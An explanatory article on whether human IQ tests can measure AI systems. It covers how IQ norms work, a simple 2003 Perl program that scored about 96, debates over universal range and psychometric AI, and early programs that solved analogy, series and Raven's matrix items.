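# IQ tests on AI systems: what the scores can and cannot show

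## What does an IQ score say about a person?

An intelligence test is a set of short problems, such as number puzzles, word definitions and picture patterns, that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. Its best-known result is the IQ score. Computer programs have taken such tests too. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) traces the practice to the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program to solve the geometric analogies in intelligence tests. Websites now rank chatbots by IQ. It helps to know how psychologists calculate a person's IQ score before judging what a program's score can show, because the calculation is based on people's results.

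### From items to a score

Test developers start with a stock of items, which are individual questions or puzzles. They try the items out on a sample of people and measure each item's difficulty as the percentage who solve it (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015, *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*). They tend to discard items that everybody or nobody solves, because these don't distinguish one person from another. For example, a 1962 revision of a well-known puzzle test for able adults dropped 12 of its 48 main items because they added nothing to the spread of scores (Yang and Kunda, 2023, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*).

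The developers then give the finished test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results determine how raw scores convert to IQ scores. The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests for more than half a century. The norm group for the current adult version, the WAIS-5 (2024), consisted of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the sample closely matched US census figures for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. There were 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band.

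Suppose that a woman of 30 does better than 84 percent of her age band. On a bell curve that rank lies one standard deviation above the mean. Statisticians write this distance as z = 1, and the formula

IQ = 100 + 15z

turns it into an IQ of 115. The Wechsler tests take an extra step on the way. The raw score on each subtest first becomes a "scaled score", with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 among people of the same age, and a table then converts the sum of the scaled scores into an IQ. In the *WISC-V Score Report* (2013), a specimen for the children's version, scaled scores that sum to 67 give an IQ of 97 and a place at the 42nd percentile. This agrees with the formula: 97 is z = −0.2, and 42 percent of a bell curve lies below that point.

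The specimen also gives a 95 percent confidence interval, from 91 to 103, since the same child would probably score slightly differently on another day. The interval's width depends on the standard error, 15√(1 − r), where r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from measurement error. The WAIS-5's average reliability of 0.97 gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval for an adult's IQ extends roughly five points either way.

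A raw score has no IQ value until someone chooses a norm group. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provides tables for the children's test. In these tables, a child who has just turned six needs 31 or 32 points on Vocabulary to score three standard deviations above the mean, while a child who has just turned eleven needs 45 or 46. For adults, Pearson's *WAIS-5 sample score report with demographically referenced scores* has a separate column that compares the examinee with people aged 20 to 34, whatever the examinee's age.

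Norms also go out of date. For most of the last century, each generation in the United States did better on these tests than the one before, by about 3 IQ points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. A person who takes an old test therefore gets a score that is too high. Winter and colleagues compared the WAIS-5 with older Wechsler tests in two groups, of 186 and 98 people, who took an old and a new test in varying order. The gain had shrunk to 1.2 points a decade, though they caution that the samples were small and that the result does not cover children. Even differences of this size matter in American courts, which have often adjusted IQ scores for old norms when deciding whether a defendant has an intellectual disability. Since 2002, defendants found to have one cannot be executed.

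### A ranking, and a thin one at the top

An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 741 scores that high, so a norm group of 2,000 holds about three of them. But the WAIS-5 compares people within age bands, and a band of 180 people would hold, on average, a quarter of one such person, so most bands would hold none. An IQ of 145 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on a comparison with people who did equally well.

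On the children's test, the number of children falls quickly as scores rise. Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in its norm sample reached 150 on any of its many composite scores, which include the full IQ. By the bell curve, one child in 20 million would have an IQ of 180. The publisher nevertheless extended the composite scales to 210 at the request of an association for gifted children, and checked the extension on 108 highly gifted children whose results psychologists had supplied. The highest full IQ among them was 162, so the gifted sample provided no support for the extended IQ scale above that score.

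Besold and colleagues point out that IQ scores, like finishing positions in a race, give an order but not quantities. This is true even in the middle of the scale, where most people score. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, and the 15 points between 100 and 115 need not represent the same amount of ability as the 15 points between 130 and 145. IQ is based on standard deviations in a group of people, so Besold and colleagues find it unclear what an IQ of 524 would mean if a machine obtained one.

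### What the items ask for

Some items are number series. Besold and colleagues give the example 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, where each number is one more than twice the previous number, so the next is 127. Vocabulary items ask what a word means. In digit-span tasks, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it as heard, backwards or in ascending order. This tests how much someone can hold and rearrange in mind.

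In a matrix item, the person sees a grid of shapes, often three by three, with the last cell empty, and picks from up to eight choices the shape that completes the pattern. For example, the number of shapes might grow by one along each row while their shading changes down the columns. The best-known test of this kind is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John C. Raven developed in the 1930s for a study of intellectual disability in families. Yang and Kunda describe the practical reasons for its form. Raven had to test parents and children at home, at school and at work. A full test took hours, some of the adults could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions.

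The standard version has 60 items in five sets. It starts with patterns that almost anybody can complete and gets harder in small steps, so that each item prepares the person for the next. On the practice items, the examiner shows which answer is right but never explains why, because the test measures the ability to find the relation.

Raven's is a single-format test, in which every item is the same kind of puzzle. The Wechsler scales are batteries, which combine many kinds of task. The WAIS-5 has 20 subtests, and seven of them make up the full-scale IQ. Three of the seven use vocabulary, matrices and digits. In the other four, the person says what two words have in common, copies designs with blocks, balances pictured scales and quickly matches symbols to numbers. Measuring a full-scale IQ takes 45 minutes, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025).

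A battery also yields separate scores for different abilities, which a single-format test cannot do. These scores can differ widely. The child in the specimen report had an unremarkable IQ of 97 but scored 111 on visual-spatial tasks and 82 on working memory, a score that 88 percent of children the same age would equal or beat.

The rules for giving a test are also based on observations of people. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* explains why the WAIS-5 sets a strict time limit for problems with pictured scales and none for matrices. Given enough time, people of low ability eventually solve the scale problems, but extra time did not help them solve the matrices. The norms apply to a test given under those conditions, and a different kind of test-taker might need different conditions.

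### Why a short test predicts other performance

A person's score on puzzles made of triangles and dots can indicate something about their vocabulary, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern early in the twentieth century and proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists call the corresponding statistical factor the general factor, or g. It is a latent trait, meaning an ability that researchers infer from answers to test items rather than observe directly.

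A toy version of the model shows how prediction works. Let m be a person's score on a matrix test and v the score on a vocabulary test, both in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that

m = 0.8g + (something specific to matrices)

v = 0.7g + (something specific to vocabulary)

The numbers 0.8 and 0.7, invented for this example, are the tests' "loadings" on g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two tests is the product of the loadings, 0.56. If someone scores 130 on the matrices, two standard deviations above the mean, the best guess for their vocabulary score is 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, or about 117 on the IQ scale. The guess may be well off for any one person, but even though the matrix test contains no words, predicting vocabulary from it is more accurate across many people than guessing the average for everyone.

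Spearman concluded that the content of a test hardly matters as long as its scores correlate with g, which he called the indifference of the indicator. Raven's test owes its standing to how well its scores correlate with those of other intelligence tests. Yang and Kunda report that researchers place it at the centre of the map of such tests for this reason. Pearson, which publishes the WAIS-5, likewise bases the test's IQ on seven subtests instead of ten partly because, it claims, the seven relate more closely to g. It also claims that they better predict outcomes such as school achievement.

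Psychologists still argue about what g is and how it relates to narrower abilities. Raymond Cattell split it into fluid intelligence, the ability to see new relations, and crystallized intelligence, the judgment a person has built up through learning. A short test keeps much of its practical value despite this dispute, because prediction needs only the correlations. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo stress that a loading on g is itself a correlation across some group of test-takers, and does not automatically carry over to a very different group. A high matrix score suggests that a person has a good vocabulary only because the two go together among people.

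### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists use "validity" to describe whether a score means what someone takes it to mean. In the first half of the twentieth century, theorists treated validity as a fixed property of a test that a statistic could express, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. The current professional standard in the United States, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, rejects this view. Its first chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in suitable courses does not show that the same scores are suitable for judging their teachers.

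Some theorists object that this definition conflates what a score means with what people do with it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition and sees combining the two as progress. The disagreement does not affect the standard's practical rule that anyone who proposes an interpretation beyond those the developer has supported must supply the evidence for it.

An interpretation of a test score may be wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the ability, or because something irrelevant, such as coaching, raises or lowers the scores. Raven's test became so well known that people might have memorized the answers, and parallel versions with new items appeared in 1998. How test-takers reach their answers can also matter. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, *Validity* notes, it becomes important to find out whether they reason or merely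 apply a procedure that works only for those items. If the claim is only about whether they solved the problem, their method may not matter.

### Four uses of the tests on computer programs

People who give intelligence tests to programs draw conclusions of four kinds, and these need very different evidence.

Giving an IQ test to a program can refute the claim that whatever passes the test must be intelligent, because a plainly unintelligent program that passes is a counterexample. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, a 2003 experiment used a small program in this way, to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines.

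Researchers also write programs to study the test or human thinking, rather than to find out whether the program is intelligent. The percentage of people who fail an item shows that the item is hard, but not why. A program that imitates the steps of a human solver can help explain the difficulty. For example, the hard items may take more steps, and researchers can check this explanation against people's answers.

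A third use is to compare AI systems with each other by counting how many of the same items each one solves. This doesn't require a human norm group, although Besold and colleagues suspect that many researchers still assume, without saying so, that the better program is the more intelligent one.

The most ambitious use of an IQ test on an AI system is to place the system on the human scale. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, to let it take a battery of tests that would yield "an actual IQ score". Saying that a chatbot has an IQ of 120 also places it on that scale. Such a claim compares the system with the human norm group and usually assumes that the correlations that make a short test informative about people also hold for the system. It therefore requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a machine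 with the same level of the ability would have the same chance of solving each item.

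## What follows when a simple program gets an average score?

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human mean of 100. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and many of its lines only read in questions, formatted answers or explained the code. Either a program this simple can have average intelligence, or an average score does not show that it does.

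### How the program answered

A user typed each question into a box on a web page. The program, written in Perl, identified the kind of question from its wording and applied its rules for that kind. A small change in wording could make it fail. Sanghi and Dowe proposed fixing this with lists of keywords, so that any question containing "which" and "series", for example, would count as a series question.

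For number series, the program checked each series against a few common types. In 7, 10, 13, 16 the difference stays the same, and in 3, 6, 12, 24 each number is double the last. It also had rules for squares, cubes, Fibonacci sequences (where each number is the sum of the previous two) and some mixtures. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32.

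The program could also solve a word puzzle in which the test-taker has to find two letters that finish one word and start another. For "wi..nt", one answer is "se", which makes "wise" and "sent". The program searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that do both.

Sanghi and Dowe list nine common kinds of question, and the program could not yet handle six of them: matrices of numbers or letters, walking directions, comparisons of height, letter codes, odd-one-out questions and pictures. They say it also could not yet handle series with a gap in the middle, such as 10, 20, ?, 40, 50, but in 2012 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo listed these among the items it could do. Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 paper is probably the better guide, since it reports the scores.

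The program had help. Someone retyped most of the questions in a form that it could read, so "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". When it couldn't take a question that had n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, because that is what a random guess earns on average:

(1/n) × 1 + ((n − 1)/n) × 0 = 1/n

Suppose a test has 40 questions with four options each, and the program can read 20 of them and gets 16 right. It then receives another 5 marks for the 20 questions it can't read, which makes 21. People guess too, and a program could easily pick answers at random, so the rule only gives it the marks it would get on average by guessing.

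### Twelve scores and their spread

| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by Eysenck | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Mean of all twelve | 96.27 |

Eight of the twelve tests came from a paperback of IQ tests that the psychologist Hans Eysenck published for general readers, and the other four came from websites. None was a clinical battery like the Wechsler scales. Sanghi and Dowe give no details of any norm groups, only a human average for each test, which for I.Q. Test Labs is a range from 80 to 120.

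Eight of the twelve tests were Eysenck's, and the program averaged 105.5 on them. On the other four, which came from websites, it averaged about 78. The overall mean of 96 therefore depends a good deal on which tests were chosen. If each of the five sources counted once, the mean would be 83.

Sanghi and Dowe attribute the spread in scores to the content of the tests. The program did well on items that required calculation, logic and patterns, and badly on those that required general knowledge and language. They add that people often find the second kind easier.

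A person's scores on different IQ tests rarely differ as much as the program's did. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 among people (an invented figure). The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of 15√(2(1 − 0.8)), or about 9.5 points. The program's scores of 108 and 59 are 49 points apart, which is more than five standard deviations. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a million would show such a gap. An average of 96 was therefore a poor guide to how this program would do on the next test, though it would be a fair guide for a person.

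### Measuring the program or refuting the test

One could take the score as a measurement and conclude that the program has average intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe allow for this, saying that a program that scores between 90 and 110 arguably has average intelligence, though ideally it shouldn't score over 120 on one test and under 50 on another. The program's scores stayed within those limits.

However, their definition of IQ fits a program badly. They use the older one, mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a twelve-year-old who performs like a typical fourteen-year-old has an IQ of 117. It's hard to say what a program's actual age would be, or why it should matter.

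The other reading treats the program as a counterexample. It targets the claim that an IQ test has universal range, meaning that the test measures the same thing in any test-taker whatever, whether human, animal or machine. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an IQ test has universal range, then anything that scores about 100 on it has about average human intelligence.
2. The Perl program scored about 100 on some IQ tests.
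3. The Perl program does not have average human intelligence.
4. Therefore those tests do not have universal range.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo interpreted the experiment this way. Sanghi and Dowe were less definite in the 2003 paper. They wrote that "some might make" the conclusion that the program was intelligent, and then suggested another explanation. They argued that an IQ test is easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions and checks the answers against a key. In the Turing test, by contrast, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine to try to tell which is which, and can choose each question based on the last answer. A judge could have exposed the Perl program at once by asking it why 19 follows 11.

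The argument is valid, so how convincing it is depends on its premises. Premise 1 follows almost directly from the meaning of universal range. It needs some allowance for luck, since one score of 100 might be a fluke, but the program scored between 95 and 112.5 on all eight of Eysenck's tests. A defender of IQ tests could reply that psychologists never claimed universal range. This is a fair defence of psychologists who test people, but it doesn't help someone who reports a program's IQ as a measure of its intelligence without further evidence, because that person relies on universal range or something close to it.

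One objection to premise 2 is that a human did some of the reading for the program, and reading a question is part of answering it. Sanghi and Dowe admit this and reply that a better parser, the part of a program that breaks down text, would reduce the need for help. Their reply is plausible for "wi..nt", where retyping changed only the format. The program's low scores on other tests don't undermine the premise, because a counterexample to a universal claim needs only one case. But they do limit the argument, which shows that the tests on which the program did well lack universal range and leaves open whether some other test might have it.

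Even the low scores overstate the program's ability. A person with an IQ of 59 can usually hold a conversation and learn a new task from a demonstration, and the program could do neither.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which needs support from outside the test. Anyone who judged the program's intelligence by its IQ score would have to reject the premise. That support is easy to find here, because anyone can read the code. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo quote a mainstream definition of intelligence that includes planning, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. The Perl program applied fixed rules to a few formats and could not learn others.

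Philosophers have long used the same kind of argument against the Turing test. Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length as a branching tree and replies by following the branches. In lecture slides on the example, Grant (2022) separates two questions: whether something must pass the Turing test to be intelligent, and whether anything that passes must be intelligent. Blockhead bears only on the second question, as does the Perl program. Nobody could build Blockhead, because the tree would be too large, but a student built the Perl program in a few weeks.

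The refutation takes less work than a measurement. It requires only one program and no norm group, because it uses the test's own scoring rule to show what follows from it. It also doesn't affect the test's validity for people, since a Perl script's score doesn't change the correlations between people's scores and their other abilities. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo themselves call IQ tests a very good instrument for measuring human intelligence.

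### When the system's intelligence is itself in dispute

Hardly anyone would call the Perl program intelligent, but people disagree about current AI systems. In *Yes AI is intelligent prove me wrong*, Meyer (2026) holds that modern AI has passed all the traditional tests of intelligence, above all the Turing test. *Defining Intelligence*, a 2024 article in the journal *Intelligence*, instead finds more evidence of "artificial achievement and expertise" than of artificial intelligence.

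If we apply the numbered argument to a chatbot with an IQ score of 120, premise 3 becomes the point in dispute. A sceptic reasons that the test must lack universal range because the chatbot isn't intelligent, while an enthusiast thinks the test is good and concludes that the chatbot must be intelligent. Both accept that a chatbot with this score is intelligent if the test has universal range, so the score can't settle their disagreement.

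There is also no short list of rules to read, as there was for the Perl program. The evidence has to come from what the system does outside the test, and people weigh it differently. Meyer, for example, thinks an AI system explained English pronouns better than many ordinary speakers would. To those who object that the system doesn't understand, he replies that native speakers use "him" correctly without knowing what an accusative is, and nobody calls them stupid.

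A more modest argument avoids the dispute. If a score means the same for a system as for people, the system should be able to do what nearly all people with that score can do. If it fails at one of those things, the score has different implications for it, whether or not the system is intelligent. The Perl program illustrates this too. In one question that Sanghi and Dowe discuss, a man called Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more, and the test-taker has to work out how far he is from where he started. Most adults who score 108 could at least draw the route, even if they had forgotten Pythagoras's theorem and couldn't get the answer of five, but the program could not accept the question as input.

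This version of the argument refutes only the implication that someone has checked, and a newer system may pass a check that an older one failed. A sceptic could not use the argument against a system that passed every check.

The Perl program's scores on Eysenck's tests show that a system can get an average score without being intelligent, and this remains true however capable later systems become. Anyone who wants to infer intelligence from a chatbot's score on such a test therefore needs evidence about chatbots. Meyer's appeal to passed tests is weak for this reason, at least for tests that a simple program can also pass. His appeal to the quality of the system's explanations doesn't have this weakness.

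### Two defences of testing machines

Eight years after the Perl program, Detterman (2011) challenged Watson's makers. *A challenge to Watson* offered a specially constructed test battery for any computer, with two levels. At the lower level, programmers could give the computer data and then add algorithms to organise them. At the higher level, they had to supply all the algorithms before any data, and the computer then had to organise the information for itself, as people do. Only a computer that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

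On Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's interpretation, the programmers know in advance what types of test the computer will face on the lower level, but not on the higher one. The Perl program clearly belongs on the lower level, since Sanghi and Dowe had studied many IQ tests to find out which kinds of item come up most. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that it came closer to the higher level because it passed tests it had not seen before. This seems too generous, because the items were new to the program but the kinds of item were not. Besold and colleagues also say that the full challenge admits only algorithms that nobody has specialised for a set of tasks, and the Perl program was written specifically for IQ tests.

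Detterman's higher level is therefore a serious answer to the counterexample. The program succeeded because its makers knew what the test would contain, and at the higher level they wouldn't know. But accepting this answer means conceding that the score isn't enough by itself. If the same score counts for more when nobody has prepared the system, an examiner also has to know how the system came to be able to answer.

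The higher level, with its unseen tasks, excludes the Perl program but may not exclude every simple program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that some simple algorithms, supplied in advance as Detterman required, can outperform people on a varied set of new, randomly generated tasks.

In 2003, the same year as the Perl program, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski offered a more ambitious defence. They proposed to define AI research itself by psychological tests, an approach they called psychometric AI. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* that the paper on the Perl program could have ended an already fading line of research, while Bringsjord and Schimanski were trying to revive it.

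Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, starts by defining a system as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. He then widens the range to every established test of mental ability, including tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical skill. Psychometric AI aims to build systems that perform at least solidly on all of these tests.

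Bringsjord traces the idea to Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, who complained in 1973 that psychologists studied small pieces of the mind and never put the results together. One of his suggestions was to write a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler scale for adults. The program would also have to take in the instructions for each task. That condition matters because the Perl program's makers had to build in what each kind of question required.

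Critics objected in 1987 that a machine would need special preparation for every task in an IQ test, so a good result would prove little. Bringsjord thinks this is true of narrow tests but not of broad ones. He mentions a Wechsler subtest made up of general questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. A program with rules for series and word endings could not answer them.

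The Perl program is not a counterexample to psychometric AI, because it didn't do well on all twelve tests and scored 59 on one of them. Adding tests makes it harder for a simple program to succeed, because each new kind of item needs new rules. Yet a programmer could in principle write a specialised solver for every test and a small program to send each question to the right solver. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch" approach. To make it impractical, they recommend using many different kinds of problem, with generators that keep producing new ones.

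The definition is also too strict. Besold and colleagues point out that some people do badly on some of these tests. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis would have kept him from passing many tests of mechanical skill. If intelligence required success on all tests, he would not have been intelligent. Bringsjord's proposal works better as a plan for building capable systems than as a definition, and a plan doesn't need the "if and only if" condition.

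By 2017 neither proposal had much effect in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked at about thirty programs that solved intelligence-test problems and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. With a few exceptions, AI researchers had not begun to evaluate their systems the way Detterman wanted.

### Choosing the items that machines fail

Detterman offered to construct a special battery of tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo are sure that his colleagues could find a set that the average person passes and the Perl program fails. But a programmer could then improve the program, the psychologists would need harder tests, and the cycle would repeat.

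Website owners already go through this cycle with CAPTCHAs, which are small tasks, such as reading distorted letters, that most people can do and current programs can't. A CAPTCHA keeps programs out until someone writes one that can do the task, and then the owners need a new task. CAPTCHAs can separate people from programs without measuring intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo remark that some brilliant people struggle with the harder ones.

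They argue that a battery of items chosen because machines fail them would have the same defect. An item is included in an ordinary IQ test because it helps measure intelligence among people, and the failures of this year's programs don't show whether it does. The two criteria can even conflict. Completing a series has a high loading on g, the general factor, yet a short program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low loading, since people do it without thinking, but it was hard for programs of the time. A committee that kept dropping whatever machines could solve might drop its best items.

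The objection is to how the items are chosen. Detterman could have avoided it by selecting a broad battery using the usual psychological criteria, announcing it before any machine took it and promising to accept the result. Besold and colleagues doubt that a committee would keep to this. They suggest that if a machine finally passed, the committee would be tempted to look for another battery that people could pass and the machine could not.

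Replacing items after a pass is still sometimes justified. For example, test publishers replace items that people may have memorised. They want the new items to measure the same ability as the old ones, and they can check this by testing people. A committee that replaces items because it dislikes the result has no such check.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The Perl program shows that something can pass some IQ tests without being intelligent, so passing them is not sufficient for intelligence. Passing a test would be necessary for intelligence if everything intelligent passed it. Besold and colleagues examine six features of human intelligence tests and ask whether each casts doubt on sufficiency, necessity or both when a machine takes the test.

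| Feature of human intelligence tests | Doubt about necessity | Doubt about sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| They are centred on humans | Yes | Yes |
| Examiners give them in a particular way | Yes | No |
| Different kinds of people get specialised versions | Yes | Yes |
| Scores are relative to a population | Yes | Yes |
| Training raises people's scores only so far | No | Yes |
| They combine many abilities | Yes | Yes |

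The limited effect of training on people best explains the Perl program's average score. Practice raises a person's IQ score only up to a point, so a high score still indicates something about a person who has practised. Programs have no such limit, because their makers can devote every line of code to the test and leave them unable to do anything else. Besold and colleagues therefore count the limit against sufficiency for machines, since it is a fact about people rather than a strength of the tests.

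Over the decades, psychologists have adjusted IQ tests until they worked for people. They developed culture-fair tests, which rely less on what a particular culture teaches, so that intelligent people from other cultures would not fail. They also added a range of tasks so that being good at one kind would not be enough to pass. Besold and colleagues see no guarantee that these adjustments also work for machines. The tests may measure a specifically human kind of intelligence that an intelligent machine might lack.

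The way IQ tests are given weakens the claim that passing them is necessary for intelligence. A test-taker has to understand the instructions and then, in many tests, continue a series in the "natural" way without learning whether earlier answers were right. An intelligent system might fail because it has no suitable way to take in the question. Researchers who test animals use rewards, because animals can't follow instructions. Besold and colleagues see no effect on whether passing is sufficient for intelligence, but the Perl program suggests that there can be one. When people retype the questions to suit a machine, they may do part of the test-taker's work, which makes a pass weaker evidence of intelligence.

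One possible answer to both worries is a special version of the test for machines, like those psychologists already have for children and for people with disabilities. Besold and colleagues reply that nobody has criteria for choosing its items. It's also unclear whether the new test would still be useful for people, and if it weren't, there would be no basis for comparing machines with them. Test designers would again be tempted to pick items that machines fail.

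IQ scores are defined relative to a population, which affects what a machine's score means because there is no norm group of machines. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to score 20, which is anomalous even for people. On whether passing is necessary for intelligence, they ask what score a machine far above or far below human intelligence ought to get. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether such a machine has passed.

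Mixing abilities makes a battery harder to cheat but also harder to interpret. Arithmetic and reaction time help to distinguish between people, and quick reactions correlate somewhat with intelligence. Both are close to meaningless for a computer, since a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. A total score requires a weight for each task, and Besold and colleagues don't see how anyone could choose the weights for machines. They doubt that making the battery larger or smaller would ever produce a set of problems that is both sufficient and necessary.

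Some of these arguments have more evidence than others. A working program supports the claim that passing an IQ test is not sufficient for intelligence. Showing with a machine that passing is not necessary would take a clearly intelligent one that fails the test, and there is no such example. Sanghi and Dowe instead offer a human example, an intelligent person who speaks no English and would struggle with an IQ test in English. This shows only that passing that particular test is unnecessary, and translating it would solve the problem. Most of the other doubts concern assurances that psychologists have for people but lack for machines. Their absence doesn't prove that a machine's score is misleading, but it leaves the burden of proof with anyone who wants to rely on the score.

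Besold and colleagues conclude that human intelligence tests are not, in principle, valid for evaluating machines, but they don't want researchers to stop using them. Researchers can use a low score to investigate what a system lacks, and when an obviously unintelligent system scores well, as the Perl program did, they can investigate what the test is missing.

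## What can programs that solve test items teach about the tests and about people?

To make a program solve a test item, a programmer has to spell out every step. The program can then serve as a precise theory of how a person might solve the item.

### Two programs from 1963

The earliest programs Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found for solving test items date from 1963. One was Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, which solved items of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these figures?"

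In an example from Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, figure A shows a small rectangle inside a triangle, with a dot above both. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a Z inside a larger shape, again with a dot above. ANALOGY works as follows:

1. It splits each figure into parts.
2. It calculates how the parts relate. To test whether the rectangle is inside the triangle, it draws a line from the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the triangle. An odd number means that the rectangle is inside.
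3. It finds which parts of A reappear in B, allowing for turns, reflections and changes of size.
4. It forms a rule that turns A into B: remove the dot and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to its left.
5. It loosens the rule just enough to turn C into exactly one of the five answers. "Remove the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one" does this, and the answer is a Z to the left of the larger shape.

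When several rules work, ANALOGY picks the one that keeps the most detail. Someone had to enter each figure by hand as a list of coordinates, so the program didn't work from the drawings themselves.

Evans chose these items largely because he wanted to process line drawings and try out a form of reasoning by analogy, but his program also turned out to be informative about people. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) cites a 1980 experiment in which people took longer and made more errors on geometric analogies that needed more operations, as parts of Evans's model would suggest.

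Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote the other program, which continued series of letters. They revised their account in 1973, and Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, describe its four steps. Take the series

m a b m b c m c d m …

The program looks for simple relations between letters: the same letter, the next letter of the alphabet or the one before. It then looks for the length at which the pattern repeats, here three letters, which divides the series into mab, mbc, mcd and so on. Next it combines these findings into a rule that the first letter of each group is m and the second and third each move forward one letter from group to group. Finally it applies the rule, which gives d, e, m, e.

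Kotovsky and Simon wrote each rule in a compact notation and found that harder items had rules with more characters. Across 15 series, the rank correlation between rule length and the number of errors was 0.80 for high school students. Holzman and colleagues gave the same series to children in the first to sixth grades and found correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 in two groups. This strengthens the result, because Kotovsky and Simon had based their model on adolescents and adults.

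### Two programs for Raven's matrices

Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule account for almost all the items in the version of Raven's test for high-ability adults.

| Rule | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
| Constant | A feature stays the same along the row but changes from row to row |
| Progression | A number, size or position changes in regular steps, such as one, two and three squares |
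| Addition or subtraction | Combining the first two figures, or taking one from the other, gives the third |
| Distribution of three values | Three values, such as diamond, triangle and square, each appear once |
| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two of the three cells and is missing from the other |

Carpenter and colleagues had twelve students solve 34 items while talking aloud, and tracked their eye movements. All the students worked in small steps. They compared neighbouring cells, found one rule, and went back to look for another. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs that work this way. FAIRAVEN imitates the median student and BETTERAVEN imitates the best.

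FAIRAVEN consists of 121 if-then rules. Like ANALOGY, it can't process images, so it starts from descriptions of each cell, which Carpenter and colleagues based on those given by another group of people.

In one easy item, every cell contains a shape and a line, and the shapes in the top row are a diamond, a square and a triangle. FAIRAVEN compares the first two cells, pairs the two lines because they have the same name, and then pairs the diamond with the square because they are left over. It does the same with the next two cells and infers that each row contains one of each shape. On another pass it detects that one line is dark, one striped and one clear, so the lines also follow a distribution of three values. On a further pass it finds that all three lines are vertical, which is a constant.

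The second row follows the same rules, except that its lines are horizontal. In the third row, the first two cells contain a triangle and a diamond, each with a slanting line that isn't dark. The missing cell must therefore contain a square and a dark, slanting line. Three of the eight options have a square and a line, but only one of those lines is both dark and slanting.

FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 items, the same number as the median student. It failed the others for three reasons. It couldn't handle a distribution of two values, because it required a partner for every figure. When it paired the wrong figures, it couldn't go back and pair them differently. It also worked on all the rules at once, and could not keep track of them on items with three or four.

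BETTERAVEN has an extra component that sets goals, records which ones it has reached and backtracks when an attempt fails. It looks for one rule at a time in a fixed order, starting with constants and progressions. It can also pair a figure with nothing, which lets it find the distribution-of-two-values rule. BETTERAVEN solved 32 items, as many as the best student. The two it missed did not fit any of the five rules.

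### Why an item is hard

Raven ranked his problem types by intuition and clinical experience. A 1964 study later recorded how many of 2,256 British adults failed each item, and Carpenter and colleagues report that these failure rates determined which items newer versions kept and in what order. Neither method relied on a theory of how people solve the items.

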